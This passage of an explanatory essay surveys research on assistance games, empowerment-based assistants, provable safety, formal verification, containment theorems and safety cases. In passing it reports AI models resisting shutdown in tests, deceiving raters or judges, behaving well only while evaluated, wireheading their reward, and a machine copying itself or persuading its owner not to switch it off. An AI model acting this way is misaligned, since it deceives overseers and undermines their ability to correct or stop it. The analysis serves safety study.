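With AssistanceZero, the simulated person finished more of the house while placing and breaking fewer blocks. The last row shows that AssistanceZero did not do better only because it had more time to compute each move.

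### Modelling the builder

The simulated person in these tests was a program that imitated human players. An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulation may be of little use to real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. For data, they recorded five people building houses over 18 games. In half of the games, an experienced player acted as the assistant.

Models that only tried to maximise the reward performed much better than real people. After ten minutes they had finished at least 99% of the house, whereas people had finished 80%. They were also poor at predicting which block a person would place next. Models that imitated the recorded players predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes the one trained on all the data had finished only 41%. The best compromise was piKL, which runs a tree search but favours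 actions that are likely under the imitation model. It had finished 75% after ten minutes and predicted people's actions nearly as well as the imitation model.

This result is relevant to the long-running debate over whether people are noisily rational. In Minecraft, a mixture of planning and imitation described players' behavior well, but neither did so alone. However, every player had been given a specific house to build, so the model never had to distinguish what players wanted from what they did by mistake.

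### Tests with people

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the piKL model. They also trained an assistant by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of RLHF, in which a model learns to imitate an expert's responses. With the piKL model as the builder, AssistanceZero reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179, and the SFT assistant reduced it to 241.

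Real players then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the SFT assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

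The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce an assistant that people find useful, but weaker evidence that the method beats its rivals. The SFT assistant had been trained to predict a builder's actions in 10,000 simulated games, but had only about nine games of expert help to imitate. AssistanceZero could be trained to help for as long as its designers liked, and the training program gave it the right answer after every game.

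Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test a full RLHF assistant. They explain that raters in RLHF usually compare single responses, and that more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements. A rater could hardly judge whether it was more helpful to step left or to step up. They add that SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. That may be true, but we still don't know how well a well-designed version of RLHF for whole games would have done.

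### Two algorithms with guarantees

Nothing guarantees that AssistanceZero finds a good policy. Two papers from July 2026 prove that their algorithms do, in much simpler games.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for a person and an assistant who play T separate rounds. In each round the person has a preference θ, which may differ from the last one. She acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward. The problem is difficult because there are so many possible pairs of policies. With 20 preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ human policies and 10¹⁰ assistant policies, which makes 10³⁰ pairs.

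One simplification is to treat the assistant's policy as a row of buttons, each with a fixed response. A user who knows what she wants will press the button that gives her the best result, so the algorithm only has to search for a good row of buttons. The search is also simpler because a new response adds less when the row already has many good ones. This property, called submodularity, lets the algorithm find a fairly good row efficiently.

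How good is "fairly good"? Their measure of regret is

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best pair of policies) − (reward achieved)

where both rewards are totals over all T rounds and 1 − 1/e is about 63%. They prove that regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the two get at least about 63% of the best possible reward. Halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, so that she can announce a change of policy with a sequence of actions, it takes only four times as many. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science turns out to be true.

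The proof makes some large assumptions:

- The assistant sees the reward after each round. In CIRL it does not, and a household robot would need its owner to score every meal.
- The person follows an algorithm too. It changes her policy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn what her actions mean.
- Each round lasts one step, so nothing that the assistant does affects the next round.
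- The whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins. This excludes a recommender system that changes what somebody like Bob wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are basic limits to what an assistant can learn if preferences respond to earlier rounds.

Lazarski and Fisac instead look for games in which one action is enough to reveal the goal, as in their Tetris example. Their algorithm models a person who acts as though she were alone, then a literal robot that learns from her, and then a person who chooses her actions with that literal robot in mind. The real robot interprets its user's actions as those of this last person.

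The literal robot in the calculation has to make occasional mistakes. If it strongly expected the other shape and always acted on that expectation, a person who wanted that shape would get it wherever she put her block. She would have no reason to put it on top, so a block at the side would remain ambiguous. If the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes, she does slightly better by making her wishes clear.

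The guarantee holds when the best teaching actions for each goal differ from those for every other goal, and when teaching requires no sacrifice. The paperclip game would fail the second condition, because a person with θ = 0.52 gives up 0.04 to teach the robot. The algorithm checks both conditions before it returns an answer, and it is fast. With 1,000 goals and ten actions for each player, it has about 100,000 combinations to check.

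The method also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, and even occasional mistakes can make it fail. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 10% for the shape she wants. Someone who wants that shape always puts her block at the side, but someone who wants the other shape also does so 12% of the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, the probability rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 48%. That is still below half, so the robot builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulated block-building, so nobody knows how often real users would be clear enough for it to work.

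### From blocks to conversations

Most current AI assistants are language models trained with RLHF, and Laidlaw and colleagues see two faults in this method. Raters sometimes approve of convincing but unhelpful answers, which rewards the model for deceiving them. They also usually judge one response at a time, so the model gets little reward for asking a question that would lead to a better answer later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user wanted and covers the whole interaction.

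They outline how to train a language model in this way but have not tried it. The actions are the user's and the assistant's messages, and the state is the conversation so far. θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. A second language model plays the user, perhaps after further training on real chats. At the end, a third reads the description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

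The weakest part of this approach is its reliance on a judge to evaluate the assistant's work. A computer can score a Minecraft building by counting the wrong blocks, but there is no comparable way to score legal advice. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant would gain less from deceiving the user, since the judge knows the real task. On tasks that are hard to check, however, the assistant could gain by deceiving the judge instead. Programming is a more promising place to start because hidden tests avoid much of this problem.

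Simulating the user is another difficulty. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that an assistant trained with a language model in the user's role may learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations, and then do badly with people. Developers can train on records of real conversations instead, but recorded users can't react to anything new the assistant says. In the Minecraft study, five people's games were enough to show which simulated builders were unrealistic, but conversations vary far more than those games.

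Researchers have begun to adapt the theory to language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) noted that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. It proposes that the assistant keep a list of possible goals in ordinary English, each with a probability, and add or drop goals as the conversation goes on. This partly solves the problem of a prior that excludes the user's true goal, because the assistant can add a goal when the user first mentions it. But the assistant still has to think of the right goal and give it a sensible probability. People can also read the list to see what the assistant thinks they want.

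*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) addresses when an assistant should ask what the user means. It defines a conversational assistance game in which the user has an intent hidden from the assistant and speaks first, after which the two take turns. If the designers fix a model of how users with each intent talk, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP, and a question is worth asking when the answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next. A language model plays the user in the experiments, as in Overman and Bayati's smart-lock test, so the experiments can't establish how many questions a person would tolerate.

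### Helping without knowing the goal

Another approach avoids the question of what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, whatever she means to do with it. This ability is called empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by how much her present action a affects a future state s⁺. In a given state s, it is the average of

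log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

Suppose a robot's owner can turn left to the kitchen or right to the garden, and does each half the time. If both doors open, her choice determines where she ends up. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and with logarithms to base 2 her empowerment is 1 bit. If boxes block the garden door and she ends up in the kitchen either way, her empowerment is 0. A robot that moves the boxes raises her empowerment by 1 bit without knowing whether she wants to go into the garden.

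To estimate this in complicated settings, Myers and colleagues train one predictor of the future that knows the person's action and another that does not. The difference between them shows how much her action matters, and the robot receives it as its reward. They prove that, for a noisily rational person and a robot that looks far enough ahead,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward)

where β measures how rational she is. High empowerment therefore guarantees her a certain average reward, even though the robot never estimates her reward function. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that her rewards are spread evenly over all the possibilities. A flooded kitchen is then as likely to be what she wants as a clean one. The guarantee is an average over everything that a person might want, so it says little about somebody with a particular goal.

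They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. The empowering assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot, then add another to the same pot. The reward-inferring assistant did worse than the random one, which suggests that it was a poor example of its kind, so we can't tell from this comparison how an assistant from a well-solved assistance game would have done.

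*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers complain that an assistant starts well but then writes too much, making decisions they wanted to make themselves. When a person writes something entirely predictable, her action carries little information about the future, so the assistant may as well write it for her, but it should stop when she has a real choice. The method therefore takes existing programs and trains the assistant to continue them only while a language model's estimate of the probability of the whole continuation stays above a threshold.

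In the simulations, the assistant learned to keep writing while the running product of the probabilities of its next pieces of text stayed above about 80%. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4, the running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.35, so the assistant writes the first three and leaves the fourth to the programmer. When a language model played the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline.

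Eighteen people also tried the empowering assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions were limited in length, without knowing which was which. Of these people, 78% said they would prefer to use the empowering assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and it interrupted them much less, with about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. These results are encouraging, but each person worked on only one of two short programming problems, and the comparison did not include an assistant designed to infer what they wanted.

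Empowerment avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling wishes from mistakes, because the robot doesn't need to identify either. But the robot again has a fixed, incomplete objective. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which greatly reduces their choice of holidays. An empowering robot might try to stop them from having the child. They also note that somebody could reverse the sign of the objective and use the robot to make political opponents less powerful.

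Both methods also undervalue people's most important controls, because they measure the influence a person has when she behaves as usual, and people seldom use those controls. Suppose a person can switch her robot off each morning but does so on only one day in a hundred. The original definition of empowerment counts the most influence she could have by choosing differently, so a working switch is worth up to 1 bit. Measured by her usual behaviour, it is worth only about 0.08 bits, and a robot could easily find something else worth more, such as clearing a path to the garden.

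### What training can and cannot select

Rohin Shah, who argued for assistance over reward learning in 2020, thinks assistance games are a great framework but mainly works on other things because of how companies now build AI. If the most capable systems came from explicit planning or search, designers could write the assistance game into the program. Deep learning instead searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that performs well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds rather than in the search. For the system to be safe in the way Russell hopes, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. But training checks only what the program does on the training examples, and many programs do the same things there for different reasons.

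Suppose a company trains an assistant to ask about unclear requests, and in training the unclear requests all happen to be short. One program asks when it detects several plausible meanings. Another asks whenever a request has fewer than ten words, and both score perfectly. Then a user writes a long, careful message about closing a bank account but forgets to say which of her two accounts she means. The first program asks her which one, while the second closes one of the accounts without asking.

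AssistanceZero has a separate head for its beliefs about the goal and a search that uses them, but it did equally well with the search turned off, when the policy head chose every action alone. The policy head had learned to behave like a planner that is uncertain about the house, though its score doesn't show whether it also reasons like one.

A written list of goals, as in *Flexible Agent Alignment*, helps by letting people inspect the uncertainty. But a trained model still writes the list and chooses how to use it, so it could keep a sensible list and pursue other goals. Shah's objection applies to RLHF as much as to assistance games. A designer who has to use deep learning may therefore still prefer to reward an assistant for finding out what people want, though she can't assume that training will produce the assistant described in the theory.

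### Imitation and self-preservation

Russell thinks that training on human text makes matters worse. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told an audience in India in 2026 that AI researchers had tried to create rational behaviour until about 2020, and then "started just imitating human beings". He expects such systems to acquire people's desire to survive and their other objectives, such as getting rich and gaining power.

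If he is right, such a system breaks his first principle, because it has objectives of its own. It would also be an awkward starting point for an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues' plan starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate people, then trains it further by rewarding it for helping the user. Shah's problem would return here in a more worrying form, because a model that wanted to survive could also earn that reward by being helpful for as long as it was in training.

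In shutdown tests, some models have tried to avoid being turned off. Russell regards this as proof of a strong instinct for self-preservation, but Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, cautions that a response of this kind does not show that a model has any such motive. The motive matters to the designer because different causes need different remedies. A model that resists only because it wants to finish its task is like the coffee robot, and making it uncertain about the task could help, as it does in the off-switch game. A model that has copied a wish to survive could be entirely uncertain about what its owner wants and still have a reason to stop her from turning it off.

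## What can a proof of benefit prove?

Language models with different motives for resisting shutdown could all behave perfectly in every test. A proof can cover situations nobody has tested. But every proof starts from assumptions, and a proof that a robot is beneficial is useful to its owner only if those assumptions are true of the robot, the owner and her house.

### What Russell means by "provably"

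In his 2017 essay, Russell says he thinks researchers can, at least in simple cases, define a template for agents that are provably beneficial "under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". Such a proof would cover a class of designs, so it would apply to a particular robot only if the robot fits the template and the assumptions hold where it operates.

His one example is the off-switch game. He calls the robot beneficial if the person's expected reward is higher when the robot is available, whatever her reward function is. The theorem has the following form:

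If the machine meets conditions M, the world meets conditions W and the person meets conditions H, then for every U, the value to her with the machine is at least as great as the value to her without it.

Without the robot nothing happens, which is worth 0. If the robot waits for its owner's decision and she always decides correctly, she gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. She therefore never loses, and she gains whenever the action is good for her. This is true for each value of U separately, so it protects an owner with unusual tastes as well as a typical one. But the comparison is only with having no robot, so a robot that helped her very slightly would also count as beneficial.

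Some of the conditions are much easier to check than others:

| Condition | About | Can anybody check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks the option with the highest expected value for its owner | Machine | Yes, if engineers wrote the planner, but it is hard if training produced it |
| It thinks that the action might be harmful | Machine | Yes, if it stores its belief in a readable form |
| It can only act, wait or switch itself off, and the switch works | World | Engineers can test the switch, but cannot list everything a capable robot might do |
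| The owner knows what the action is worth to her | Person | Only indirectly |
| She approves the action exactly when it does not harm her | Person | No, because nobody can observe U |

The first condition rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries to maximise a reward signal that its owner sends. Russell points out that such a robot could do best by modifying its owner so that she always sent the highest reward, a failure that researchers call wireheading. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence of what she wants, so the robot has no reason to tamper with it and leave itself worse informed.

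The conditions about the person are the hardest to meet. Russell admits that people are irrational and weak-willed, and gives the example of chess, where one player usually loses without meaning to. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of the person's behaviour would not show which of her decisions were mistakes.

A condition that is nearly true may be good enough. In the boiler example, a botched repair was worth −50, and the robot waited for its owner as long as she erred no more than about 36% of the time. If she errs 5% of the time, a repair that would go wrong has an expected value of −0.05 × 50 = −2.5. The theorem no longer holds, because she can now lose, but her expected loss is small. At an error rate of 35%, the expected value is −17.5. At 37%, the robot stops asking her, and the expected value drops to −50. A designer who relies on conditions that are "not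 strictly true" therefore needs to know how much worse the result can get when they fail.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell and Omohundro co-wrote, makes a broader proposal for proofs about AI. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

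Suppose a cleaning robot works on a landing at the top of a staircase.

- World model: x is the robot's distance from the top stair in centimetres. The reading from its distance sensor is always within 2 cm of x. When it drives one step towards the stairs, it moves between 0 and 6 cm, depending on how slippery the floor is.
- Specification: x is always greater than 0.
- Verifier: this has to prove that x never reaches 0.

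A trained neural network decides where the robot cleans, and nobody understands how. The engineers therefore add a simple guard, which lets the robot drive towards the stairs only when the sensor reads more than 8 cm. At that reading, x is more than 6, and the robot moves at most 6 cm, so x is still greater than 0 afterwards. If the guard blocks the move, x stays the same. A robot that starts on the landing is therefore still there after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

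This proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the AI can remain uninterpretable. They also recommend the method used here for the slippery floor, which is to list everything that might happen and prove that the robot is safe in each case. They would apply the same method to people, since nobody can predict exactly where the owner will walk.

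Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Informal testing is near the bottom, and a proof short enough for a person to read is at the top. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. Proofs at those levels currently take much specialist work, but they hope that AI will do most of it. People would not have to trust the AI, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof.

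The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an early demonstration of a related method. Researchers used an automated tool to turn a neural network's learned method for adding numbers into Python code. They then proved in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it is far simpler than a proof about a household robot would be.

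### Why meeting a specification is not the same as being beneficial

The robot on the landing would meet its specification perfectly if it never left its charger. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because it then has no reason to optimize further. An assistance game has no such stopping point, since the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected reward for its owner. A specification that can be satisfied completely is much easier to write, but it leaves out most of what the owner wants. For example, the guard would not stop the robot from shredding her papers.

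*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that being easy to switch off and being beneficial are logically independent. A robot that is easy to switch off can still do harm when nobody is watching, and one that ignores the switch might leave its owner better off.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Engineers could derive the specification from an assistance game and verify that the robot is beneficial within that game. The world model would then have to describe how the owner's behaviour relates to her preferences, so the problems of learning rewards would return.

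Listing every possibility helped with the slippery floor, but it does not help here. A proof that covered every possible link between her behaviour and her wishes would have to include Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, for whom "yes" means "no", so her approval could not be used to prove any action beneficial. The engineers therefore have to exclude some possibilities by assumption, and the proof is only as reliable as those assumptions.

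### Proofs about models and the physical world

If somebody waxes the landing and the robot slides 9 cm, it may fall down the stairs. The proof will still be valid, because it covers only floors on which the robot slides no more than 6 cm.

Critics of formal verification think this problem is much worse outside such simple examples. Biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of rules to prove things from, and even with complete rules, engineers could seldom measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification as one of several techniques, but that many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

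A small probability of error in the model can add up quickly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and the robot takes one step per second for an hour a day. After a year it has taken 1,314,000 steps, and the proof guarantees only about a 27% chance that it is still on the landing. The true chance may be far higher, since most errors in the model would not send it down the stairs, but the proof doesn't establish that.

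For a single hour, the guarantee is 99.6%. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong. If the robot slid 9 cm in the middle of the landing, for example, it could stop before it got near the stairs. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, would be dangerous to switch off and need a safe backup instead.

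They have three further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. This works only for uncertainties that somebody has thought of. If the engineers had never considered wax, they would have had no reason to widen the range from 6 cm to 9 cm.

Another reply is that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But planning one disaster is easier than ruling out every disaster, because it requires knowing about only one weakness rather than all of them. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can read or check.

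Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. An inspector who read the robot's model could ask about wax. She would find that question much harder to think of if the company had given her only a list of tests the robot had passed.

Security is a further difficulty, because an attacker will look for whatever was left out of the model. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build up from simple sensors and chips that come with their own proofs and reveal any tampering.

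### Specifications that nobody can write

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises against it, as the incomplete objectives in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model did.

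Some of their own examples have this problem. The specification for household robots includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", an aim that still needs a definition. Their example of translating a program from one computer language into another is much more convincing. That specification requires both programs to do the same thing and the new one to have none of a listed set of security flaws.

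They expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two proposed definitions of harm conflict. People would still have to decide which definition was right. They also point to narrower systems that would be useful in the meantime, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a remote kill switch.

In the off-switch game, the switch keeps working because the robot has an incentive not to disable it. A proof that a kill switch cuts a chip's power when somebody sends the right signal would hold regardless of the AI's goals or how much it has learned about its owner. The proof would not cover an AI that had copied itself to other chips or persuaded its owner not to send the signal.

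### Does undecidability rule out control?

Yampolskiy doubts that people can fully control a superintelligent machine, and a mathematical proof would make his case much stronger. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers one based on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can solve this problem for every program.

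Suppose that somebody had a checker that could always determine whether running a program would harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether T stops, for every T and I. Since that is impossible, the checker cannot exist.

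For example, a household robot might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and pour coffee over its owner's papers if it found one. To determine whether this robot is harmless, the checker would have to settle a famous conjecture in number theory. Very short programs can be hard to predict even without such tricks. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

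The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a single checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, so people may still be able to verify particular programs. Rice's theorem, a more general result, implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it adds numbers correctly. The researchers who used Dafny still proved that one program does.

Engineers can also choose what to build, so a checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would have to reject some harmless programs, possibly including the robot with the prime numbers, which nobody needs. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if some strategy both blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise.

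They discuss formal verification but think it works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligent machine, they say, would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. The guard on the landing shows why this objection is not decisive. Engineers could replace the robot's network with any program, including one that can simulate every other program, and the proof would not change, because the guard checks only where the robot is about to drive.

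The guard works because falling down the stairs is easy to define and foresee. Nobody has a comparable guard for a machine that advises governments. The missing pieces are a specification and a good enough world model, and the halting problem has little to do with either.

A time limit also makes the question decidable in principle, as in the fixed-step check from *Core Safety Values*. A company could combine that check with zero-knowledge proofs to convince a regulator that its system had passed without revealing how the system works, though the check would not cover what happens after the last step.

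### How much communication does alignment require?

Even if alignment is possible, it might take too much information. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies N agents, some human and some artificial, who have M objectives. Each agent has some private information and its own prior, which need not match the others' as it does in an assistance game. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its value differ by at most ε, with high probability.

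Nayebi proves that in some cases, whatever method the agents use, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this amount, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should agree on a small set, such as the five scores in *Core Safety Values*.

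The formula alone does not justify such a strong conclusion. With 1,000 objectives, 1,000 agents and an ε of 0.001, it gives about 10¹⁰ bits, or roughly a gigabyte, ignoring the constant of proportionality. In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of Nayebi's two papers, one participant argues that training on huge amounts of text does not avoid the bound, which applies wherever the bits come from. A commenter accepts this, but replies that such training already supplies about 10¹⁵ bits and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both points are correct, but the bound is not a barrier if developers can meet it with data they already have.

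With eight billion people instead of 1,000 agents, the formula gives more than 10²³ bits. Much of this comes from N², because every pair of agents must agree. In Russell's proposal, a machine learns a separate model of each person, and people do not have to agree with one another.

Nayebi has a stronger result for a more limited class of methods, in which agents with different priors first work out a common prior and no single bit changes any agent's beliefs too much. The bound then also grows with D, the number of possible states of the world. If a state consists of only 100 yes-or-no facts, D is about 10³⁰, so the agents could never finish.

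But this is also a worst case, in which the problem has no structure to make it easier. AssistanceZero coped with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses because it could estimate each block separately. Human values surely have less structure than a Minecraft house, but they aren't arbitrary. Nayebi also proves that his agents can always reach agreement given enough messages, so his theorems show that alignment can require many messages, not that it is impossible.

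His warning about rare dangers matters more in practice. When there are many possible situations and few samples, some in which the AI does great damage will go untested. If such a situation comes up once in a million cases, 100,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. He therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative one, based on theory, testing or both. Theory helped make bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

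For the robot on the landing, the main claim might be that it will fall less than once in a thousand years of use. The proof supports one step of the argument, that the guard works if the sensor is accurate to 2 cm and the robot slides no more than 6 cm. The maker needs other evidence that these conditions hold in real houses. Suppose the maker tests the robot on 3,000 drives over assorted floors and it never slides too far. The maker can then be 95% confident that the robot slides too far less than once in 1,000 drives. But the calculation above assumed one error in a million and still gave only 27% after a year. The safety case is therefore weak even though the proof is flawless, and anyone who reads it can see that the floor tests are the reason.

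The maker could add a second sensor. If each fails once in 1,000 drives and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million drives. But a cleaning robot stirs up dust, and if the same dust blinds both sensors, the second one may add almost no protection. Mistakes like this are easy to make in a safety case because the argument can combine sound pieces of evidence in an unsound way.

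Evidence from tests is weaker still if the system can recognise a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can hardly rule out an AI that behaves well only while people are evaluating it. A proof like the one about the guard avoids this weakness because it covers everything the network might do. A good safety case would therefore use proofs wherever the AI might have a reason to mislead its testers, and tests for things that cannot mislead them, such as floors.

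For an assistant that learns what its owner wants, the hardest condition to support would be that her approval shows what is good for her. The maker could ask owners a month later whether they regretted anything they had approved. A regret rate of 2% would be some evidence of how often people make mistakes. But an assistant that had changed what its owners wanted, as the recommender system changed Bob, would score very well on this test.
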